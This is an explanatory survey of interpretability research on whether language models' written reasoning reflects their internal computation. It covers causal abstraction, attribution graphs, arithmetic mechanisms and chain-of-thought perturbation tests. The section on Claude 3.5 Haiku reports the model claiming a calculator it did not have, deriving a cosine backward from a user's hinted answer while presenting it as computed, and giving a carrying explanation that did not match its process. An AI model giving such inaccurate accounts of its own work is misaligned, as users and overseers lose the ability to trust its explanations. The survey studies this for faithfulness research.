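In experiments on very small networks, several procedures can pass the same tests in the same network. Almost any procedure can pass if there are no limits on the alignment map, which matches the steps of a procedure to the network's internal activity. People who test whether a network carries the one when it adds usually assume that it adds in one particular way, and that a good enough test would identify that way. These results cast doubt on that assumption.

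### Searching a small network exhaustively

For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had only six neurons between its inputs and its output, so the researchers could list every candidate circuit instead of relying on a search that might miss some.

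There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is true, and answer yes if either check succeeds. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

They looked for the network's procedure in two ways. In the first, they searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed, and then worked out which logical step each neuron in a circuit could be performing. In the second, they started with a formula and searched for groups of neurons that represented its intermediate results and passed every interchange intervention.

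| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits give every correct answer on their own? | 85 |
| In how many ways can one circuit be read as logical steps? | About 536 on average |
| How many formulas pass every swap? | Both of the two tested |
| How many alignment maps pass every swap? | 159 across the two formulas |

Méloux and colleagues count one formula in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but both groups carry out the same procedure. They also found that two different formulas passed the tests in one network, which is more serious for stated reasoning.

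One neuron can have two readings. Suppose it has two inputs, and its value is the number of them that are true. If a researcher sets a threshold between 0 and 1, the neuron represents "at least one is true", and if the threshold is between 1 and 2, it represents "both are true". Both readings are accurate because the neuron's value contains both pieces of information.

A network can also contain more than one procedure. For example, one half might compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" and the other as "only the first, or only the second", with the network answering yes if either half does. Each half is a circuit that computes XOR correctly on every input. But suppose only the second input is true, and someone changes the value of "at least one" to false. The first formula now predicts no, while the network still answers yes because of its other half. In this case, the change shows that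 the first formula doesn't fully describe the network.

Adding neurons increased the number of explanations that fit a network. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

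These networks are far simpler than language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to them. They add that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

### When the alignment map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. Causal abstraction then reveals nothing about how the network works. The proof makes five assumptions:

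- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network answers correctly.

The second assumption holds almost surely for transformers before training. Sutter and colleagues argue that the others are reasonable in practice, though the third can fail in some models.

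The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Suppose a network adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and finding the last digit separately, and someone wants to show that it carries. Each addition problem produces a distinct internal state, so the map can work like a lookup table. It re-encodes each state so that any single coordinate identifies the problem. One coordinate can then stand for the total of the ones digits, because the problem determines that total, which is 15 for 36 + 59.

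We then replace that coordinate with its value for 32 + 54. The new combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can assign it to any unused internal state. The carrying procedure gives 86 for this combination, so we choose an unused state from which the network answers 86. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, and there are always enough unused states because internal values can vary continuously. If we do this for every swap, the network matches the carrying procedure on all of them. But all the carrying happens in the map, which acts as a lookup table, and the network only outputs the result.

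Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. When the task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, linear maps worked much worse in the last of three layers than in the first two, while complex non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. With the most complex map, even a network with random weights passed more than 80% of swaps.

The researchers repeated the test with Pythia, a family of open language models. The sentences introduced two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stopped before naming the recipient, as in "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then chooses the other person. Only the two largest of the four models learned this task. But with a complex map, untrained models of every size, which couldn't do the task, passed 100% of the swaps.

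The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. For one algorithm on the pairs task, every kind of map stayed near 50%, the result expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most complex maps weren't powerful enough. The maps for the Pythia models also did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data.

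### What each limit on the map costs

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction in the space of internal values, so a linear map is more likely to find something the network uses. In the largest Pythia model tested, a complex map passed nearly every swap test throughout training, but a linear map became accurate only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps, though they can't justify it formally.

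Linear maps could miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored those sequences in a form no linear map captures, but they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues explain why their false "carry" was not a fluke. They prove that a linear map can produce a perfect false match whenever one direction separates the inputs into two tight enough groups and another, unrelated direction changes the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In further tests, they used the carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten, and used a review's topic (food or entertainment) to control its apparent sentiment.

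They also suggest checking for such matches by comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, one direction did both, while for the false features the two directions were at right angles. This check is useful, but it means that limiting the map is not enough without further evidence about how the network uses the variable.

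Another option is to require a separate part of the network for each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where each variable is represented. But requiring separate neurons would be too strict, because trained networks often spread a variable across many of them.

Testing the map on new inputs is probably the most useful requirement for reasoning text, because a lookup table built for one set of sums has no entries for others. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. But researchers have to decide which inputs count. A model might carry when numbers are written as digits and use another method when they are written as words, so a map that fails on words could still be right about digits. XOR has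 only four possible inputs, so there are no new cases to test.

Researchers can also ask whether an internal state represents the variable. According to Geiger and colleagues, a state represents a carry only if it contains information about whether there is one, the network uses that information, and the state can be wrong, for example by indicating a carry for 32 + 54. These conditions rule out a state that merely correlates with the carry, but not every far-fetched map. Geiger and colleagues think that even a circuit with no separate part for a variable can meet them if researchers are allowed to rewrite several of its rules at once.

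Geiger and colleagues accept even far-fetched maps when the aim is only to control a network on one fixed task. That standard is too weak for judging stated reasoning because, given the theorem, almost any model that answers correctly would count as having followed any correct procedure it wrote down.

### Form, meaning and environment

Philosophers have found a similar ambiguity in much simpler devices. *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021) describes an electrical gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high voltage means "true", but it computes OR if low voltage means "true", because its output is then true unless both inputs are false.

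One response, from the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, is to define the computation by its physical form. On this view, the gate turns certain voltages into others, and the choice between AND and OR doesn't arise. But two gates from the same factory then perform different computations if their voltages differ slightly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo instead groups voltages that have the same effect, so a gate running on water pressure can perform the same computation as an electrical one. This doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, which he regards as a separate question.

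Mark Sprevak and Oron Shagrir think that which function a logic gate computes depends partly on what its voltages represent. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the gate's immediate surroundings can be enough to determine the function. For example, if the output moves a robotic arm only when both inputs are high, the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies with the example of a gate that has low, medium and high voltages and produces three sizes of movement. It computes AND if only a large movement counts as moving the arm, and OR if a medium movement counts too.

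Fresco appeals to the wider environment. He imagines a brain circuit that receives a hunger signal and a visual signal of food, and can send a command to look for food. In a hopping mouse, the circuit sends the command only when it receives both signals, while in a golden hamster, which hoards food, either signal is enough. Fresco argues that the circuit's evolved function makes it AND in the mouse and OR in the hamster. This example seems weaker than the gate, because the two circuits send the command under different conditions, and recording their signals could reveal the difference.

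This dispute matters less for language models than for bare circuits, because a model's inputs and outputs are words and numerals that people already use with particular meanings, so nobody has to assign meanings to them. A network might still store an intermediate result in a reversed code, but that doesn't change the procedure, as with the two programs that track odd and even. Two formulas for XOR are a harder case, because their steps differ even when everyone agrees on what the inputs and outputs mean.

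### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without having to identify it. They call this relation between networks interpretive equivalence. They consider two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other.

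Nobody can examine every such network, so they use a sample. To compare networks 1 and 2, they

1. create a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task,
2. check whether network 1's internal states are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of network 2,
3. do the same for network 2, and
4. repeat with new variants.

They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's states into the other's, and the reverse. If the networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If they use different algorithms, it should be closer nearly every time. The score, called congruity, is

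congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant. Each round contains two comparisons, so s/n is about 1 for networks that can't be told apart, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva studied a task with known algorithms: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms and built a transformer for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 networks for each algorithm, with different designs and weights, all at least 96% accurate.

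Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. These scores mean that a network was closer to its own variant in roughly 79% and more than 99% of comparisons, respectively. So the score distinguished the algorithms and also reflected that the sorting algorithms have more in common with one another than with the counting ones, a partial resemblance that a yes-or-no test would miss.

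The next test gave GPT-2 and Pythia models the task of working out who received something. Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The result agrees with the earlier work, but models in one family share a design and training data, which could also make their internal states similar. The list task is stronger evidence because the networks for each algorithm varied in design.

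A congruity score also needs a baseline. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts ordinary text, congruity was 0.48 across all words and symbols. That is higher than the average within the sorting group, but it doesn't mean that predicting text and naming parts of speech are more alike than two ways of sorting. Sun and Toneva used 0.48 as the baseline and looked for kinds of text that scored higher, such as closing brackets and punctuation at the end of a sentence.

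To test stated reasoning this way, researchers would need a network known to follow the stated steps. If a model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying, they could build a transformer that carries, generate variants of it, and compare the variants' internal states with the model's. To make variants of the model too, they would need to know which of its parts don't matter for addition. For a vague step such as "take the square root", they would first have to decide which method to build.

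A low score would be hard to interpret because a language model's states contain information about wording, context and much else that a small adding machine lacks. The two might look different even if both carry digits. A better reference might be another language model whose method researchers have already traced. A high score would then suggest that the two models share a method, and researchers could compare the traced method with the stated one.

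### Is there still a fact about the stated procedure?

When several procedures fit a network, there may be no fact about which one it runs. There can still be a fact about whether it runs the stated procedure, because that procedure may not fit the network at all, just as 5 is not a factor of 12 even though 12 has several factors.

Suppose a model says it carried when adding two numbers. Researchers agree on which maps to allow, then swap in the ones total from 32 + 54. The network answers 96, but carrying predicts 86. Researchers can then rule out carrying for that sum under that map, without first choosing among any other procedures that predict 96. For some of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, none of the formulas they tried had a perfect map, so these tests can reject candidates as well as accept them.

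Limits on the map have to be set first, because under the theorem, if maps are unlimited, any procedure that gives the same answers as the network counts as a causal abstraction of it. A procedure that gives different answers on ordinary questions still fails, since a causal abstraction has to match the network when nobody intervenes. For example, if the written steps lead to 95 and the model answers 94, no map can make those steps a correct account of the answer.

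Ruling out a procedure is harder in a language model than in a network with six neurons. Researchers can't try every map between the model's internal states and the procedure's variables, so they may fail to find a carried digit because they looked in the wrong place. That failure is stronger evidence against carrying when the same search finds other variables the model is known to use, and when the model's mistakes fit a different method.

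If the stated procedure and another procedure both pass, the evidence doesn't favour the stated one. Both may be true, as in the network with two halves, or one may be a more detailed version of the other. They may also be rivals that no available test can separate. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but predict the same results. Predicting a model's answers may not require choosing between the rivals, but finding out whether the model carried a digit does.

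## Cases where the internal method has been traced

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined whether a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, carries a digit when it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how it added 36 and 59 in a single forward pass, then compared what they found with the model's own account. They mapped the influences inside the network and inferred a procedure from that map, rather than choosing a procedure in advance and searching for its variables.

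### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal states behind one of a model's outputs and how they influence each other. Single neurons are poor units for such a diagram because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

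For each prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. They discard the weak influences and group similar features by hand. The second network does not reproduce the first exactly, so the graph also contains uninterpretable "error nodes" that represent the difference between them.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

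### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 contained two main paths:

- Rough size: a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- Last digit: a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

Together they give 95. The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do.

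The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9.

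In another conversation, the researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They also traced how Haiku produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it hadn't switched to another method.

| Part of the explanation | What the graph contained |
|---|---|
| 6 and 9 determine the last digit, 5 | A matching feature |
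| Carry the 1 | No matching step |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No matching step; the rough size supplied the tens digit |

The explanation is right about where the 5 came from but apparently wrong about the 9. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this may be because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such explanations to follow.

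Haiku gave this explanation only after answering, so the result doesn't show that carrying steps would have no effect if the model wrote them first. If it wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later passes could use the 1, leaving 3 + 5 + 1 to compute. Some evidence suggests that writing steps changes the computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that different features are active when a model reasons in writing than when it answers directly. Pan and colleagues describe research that found neurons in Llama-2, an open model from Meta, that hold partial results such as carried digits. So "I carried the 1" could be true when a model writes out the steps, even if it is false when the model does the same sum in one pass.

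### Three calculations in writing

Lindsey and colleagues also traced Haiku while it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In one problem, it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, which matches what the model wrote, and the researchers count this chain-of-thought as faithful.

In another problem Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't readily work out in one pass. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making a statement without caring whether it is true. They allow that the model might have done some work they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

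The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Haiku would have to multiply it by 5. The graph showed that Haiku divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote that down as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku became less likely to write 0.8.

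The researchers also tried changing the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning ended at whatever answer was suggested. In the square root problem, Haiku still got 8 and the correct final answer, though with some second-guessing. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, and its results agree with both graphs.

The cosine of 23423 is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and checking it with a calculator might reveal no error. The next line correctly multiplies 0.8 by 5, and the final answer may well depend on that step. But the text misrepresents where the 0.8 came from. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the chain is incomplete because it leaves out the user's suggestion, even if the answer depends on every written number.

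### What a trace can miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those they explain only a small part of what the network did. The cosine problem was somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about the result before they looked, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have a harder task.

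The work is also slow. Anthropic reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, while a long chain-of-thought can be thousands of words long. This is why *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a less detailed method that can cover more examples.

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier tokens a pass draws on. The graphs don't trace what caused the attention pattern. This gap matters particularly in the cosine case, because the graphs can show that the 4 from the user's message led to 0.8, but not why the model used the user's message at all.

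Because of these gaps, the failure to find a cosine calculation is fairly weak evidence on its own. The failure to find a carry is somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers found another method that leads to the answer and showed that part of it controls the last digit in a different text.

### Numbers on clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a number's internal state resembles its position on several clocks at once, plus its position along a line. On a clock with T hours, the number a has the coordinates

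cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that models represent a number much like the positions of the hands on several clocks, mainly ones with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. It calls this representation a generalised helix because the tip of a clock hand would trace a helix if it moved steadily forward as it turned. To add two numbers, each hand is turned by the first number and then by the second.

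| Hours on the clock | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by changing one number in a sum and then inserting a state that contained only the original number's helix coordinates. This moved the model towards the original answer almost as well as inserting the original number's real state did. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

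They then traced the process through GPT-J's layers. In the middle of the network, attention moves the two helices to the last token. A few layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into the answer.

They couldn't find out exactly how those layers combine the helices. They suspect that the network uses an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b),

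but they could not isolate that calculation. They also warn that the clocks might be only one of several methods a model uses, and they found weaker evidence for them in Llama than in the other two models.

### An addition module in Llama

Feucht and colleagues traced part of how Llama 3.1 8B does addition. The evidence that the model turns "six months after August" into 8 + 6 = 14 pointed to its 18th layer. There they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that account for most of its contribution to addition. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off the layer's other neurons instead lowered it only to 86%.

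The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group works out the sum on one clock. The same neurons handle plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article from Goodfire, where much of this research took place, gives a reason for using several clocks. Neighbouring numbers are very close together on a clock with 100 hours, but a clock with two hours can separate 17 from 16 and 18. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, Llama shifted towards neighbouring answers.

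Llama represents the months internally as a circle, but at the position where it produces its answer, the researchers couldn't reliably find that circle until several layers after the addition.

A correct internal step doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal states from wrongly answered month questions into addition problems, Llama gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of tests. If Llama had written "October is month 10, and 10 + 20 = 30" before giving a wrong month, that explanation could still have described its computation accurately.

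To change Llama's answers by moving the clock hands, the researchers had to enlarge the clocks to about ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Feucht and colleagues also didn't work out how Llama converts 14 into February.

### Looking one digit ahead

Some models write a sum one digit at a time from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before writing the later ones. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that these models look only one column ahead to predict a carry. For 147 + 293, the hundreds give 1 + 2 = 3 and the tens give 4 + 9 = 13, which guarantees a carry, so the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the tens give 4 + 5 = 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the ones. A model that ignores the ones has to guess between 3 and 4.

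Two open models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, were tested on five groups of 100 sums. Both had trouble with the first digit in the two groups where the middle digits add up to 9, and did well in the other three. One of the difficult groups contained sums such as 256 + 142, which involve no carry. A forgotten carry can't explain the mistakes in that group, and a model that worked from right to left wouldn't be expected to make them.

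The pattern of errors is better evidence for Baeumel and colleagues' rule than the models' overall accuracy. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But the calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common, at 10 of the 100 possible pairs. A model that guessed whenever the sum was 9 would be right about 95% of the time. Most of the measured figures are higher, so the models may be doing somewhat better than guessing.

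### Are these rival procedures?

Some of these accounts, such as "near 92 and ends in 5" and "turn the clocks", could describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Haiku's path for the last digit does the same job as a ten-hour clock, and its estimate of the sum's rough size is what one would get from reading a 100-hour clock imprecisely.

Using a lookup table differs from turning a clock because the table stores a separate result for each pair of numbers, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, while turning a clock applies one rule to every pair. A network could use either method, and the studies don't show which, because Kantamneni and Tegmark never isolated the step that combines the two numbers. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and colleagues that found a "bag of heuristics" in language models, meaning many simple detectors and no single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark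 followed that study in choosing their models but still concluded that the models use clocks. This disagreement may be partly about how regular a collection of detectors must be to count as an algorithm.

The lookahead finding is about which columns affect the first digit, not whether a model handles each column with a table or a clock. It applies most directly to models that write digits separately. GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B produce a two-digit answer as one token, so they have no later digits to look ahead to.

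These differences matter less for a claim about carrying, because none of the accounts includes the schoolbook procedure. On a clock with 100 hours, for example, turning by 36 and then by 59 leads to 95 without a carry. "I added 36 and 59" is correct under all of the accounts, but these studies don't support the more detailed "I carried the 1" when the model answers without writing steps.

### Shortcuts alongside the steps

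The graph for the Dallas question contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas. A year earlier, in *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in Llama-2 7B. When the model reasoned in writing about invented categories, it generated answers along several routes at once, some starting from the question and others from the steps it had written. According to Pan and colleagues, these routes come together in the later layers.

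That result came from one fairly small model on an artificial task, but later work found the same thing more widely. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they investigated in Haiku involved several mechanisms in parallel, sometimes in competition. Shortcuts based on direct associations can also account for much of a model's success. Pan and colleagues cite research on questions that require two linked facts, in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three without those shortcuts.

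Pan and colleagues infer that a chain-of-thought can capture at most one of the routes to an answer. This seems too strong, since a text can give more than one reason. A model could write that it associates Dallas with Austin and also that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin.

In the Dallas case, the model did use the intermediate step through Texas. When the researchers swapped in California, the answer changed to Sacramento, even though the direct connections were still there. But because they chose how strongly to activate the new features, the experiment doesn't show how much each route contributed in the normal run, or whether the model would have said "Austin" without the fact about Texas.

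### Hidden steps and missing values

Some newer designs replace the written steps with internal vectors that the model passes to itself. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined whether such a model still computes each intermediate value. They used CODI, a training method in which one network learns to solve each problem both by writing out every intermediate value (the "teacher") and by producing six hidden vectors and then the answer (the "student"). Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

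In each problem, the model receives a list of numbers. It starts with the first, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

s(t) = s(t−1)·x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

For 6, 9, 4, the first step gives 6·9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5. The second gives 5·4 + 1 = 21.

On two-step problems such as this one, Liang and Pan could read the middle value, here the 5, from the hidden vectors. The last number, 4, took a separate route directly to the position where the model answers, and the model combined the two numbers there. Interventions supported this account. When the researchers changed the second number in the list, they could recover the original answer by restoring the internal state at the start of the hidden steps. When they changed the last number, restoring the hidden steps never helped, but restoring the state at the answer position did.

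Both middle values appeared in three-step problems, but only the last one or two appeared in longer problems, including those with 31 steps. When the researchers divided by a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last middle value was unreadable on long problems.

Their explanation is that the model doesn't always need the early values. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so ten different earlier values lead to each result. About 59% of the possible multipliers lose information because they share a factor with 50. So the answer depends mostly on the last few numbers and a rough summary of what came before. If the divisor is prime, no multiplier loses information, and the model has to keep track of everything.

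The teacher's written steps therefore describe the student's computation well on short problems but poorly on long ones, even though training pushed teacher and student towards the same internal state. Giving the student up to 20 hidden vectors did not reliably make the missing values appear. Those values may have been present in a form the researchers couldn't read. Restoring the hidden vectors still helped somewhat after the researchers changed earlier numbers in the list, so the vectors held some information about those numbers. The student was also very small, with three layers, and saw only artificial problems.

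## Changing the reasoning text at test time and in training

Researchers can test whether a model's answer causally depends on its written reasoning by editing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes. This is much quicker than tracing the network's internal steps, so they can do it for thousands of chains of thought.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that later researchers have adapted. Each looks for a different way in which the text could fail to describe how the model reached its answer:

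- Cut the chain short and ask for the answer. If it is the same as before, the model may have settled on it before writing the rest.
- Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer is the same, the model may be ignoring what it wrote.
- Reword the beginning of the chain and let the model continue. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried hidden information.
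- Replace the chain with dots. If accuracy is as good as with real reasoning, the benefit comes from the extra computation and not from what the text says.

The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. The table shows the share of answers that changed for four of the question sets, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake.

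| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, but the answers there still depended on the reasoning more than answers on most other datasets did. Reasoning can change answers from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the answers depend on it.

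Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning hardly affected it. Both results suggest that the model benefited from the meaning of the text. But nobody had trained this model to use dots. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which trained models did almost as well with filler as with written steps when a network could work out the parts of the task at the same time, but not when the steps had to be done in order.

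One of the algebra questions shows how the mistake test works. In an imaginary country, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The question asks what percentage of all people own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model then calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

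The 6% is good evidence that the model used the altered number, because the written method gives exactly 6% with that number. The final choice is less informative, because the option closest to 6% was 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had chosen it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the altered step.

Larger models depended less on the text. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often answer confidently without writing out its reasoning. They acknowledge that they had no separate way to find out how the model actually reached its answers.

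### Harder questions make the text matter more

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* examines the effect of difficulty in more detail. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an arithmetic operation, while others added a false claim, such as a confident statement of the wrong answer.

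Google's Gemma 2 9B produced 21,238 of these continuations. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B and a small DeepSeek model whose training focused on reasoning. The percentages for each model show how often it followed the altered step to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma's original accuracy | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
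| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because at first only the school mathematics problems had altered numbers. The researchers added false claims to those problems too, and Gemma followed them 6.5% of the time. When they altered numbers in the hardest arithmetic problems, it followed the error 64.5% of the time. The size of the change made little difference. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate at which Gemma followed errors ranged from 7.5% for school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

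Two people who checked a sample of the classifications thought the automatic method had overcounted errors on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random subset, they put the rate at 24% instead of 44%. They found lower rates for MMLU (15%) and school mathematics (0%), so the ranking did not change.

When a model recovered, the researchers also tried to determine whether it had silently ignored the alteration or openly corrected it. This distinction was much less reliable. The share counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the model that classified the responses.

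A model that recovers from one false step may still depend on the rest of its written reasoning for its answer. Suppose a model writes that three boxes of four pens hold 12 pens, and someone changes 12 to 17. The question is still in the model's context, so the model can multiply 3 by 4 again, continue with 12, and use the later steps it writes. The recovery shows only that the altered line didn't determine the answer.

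### Steps that look important and steps that are

Readers are not good at judging which lines of a model's reasoning matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. In one line, the model suspects an error in how it set up the problem and decides to check. In a later line, it suspects an error in the coordinates of a point, and this time it has found a sign error. The lines look equally important, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

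Du and colleagues measured this by making the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. They define the step's importance as its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before the step)

The second check has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 0.1 in either direction. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered mathematics problems, only about 2% of its steps met this standard.

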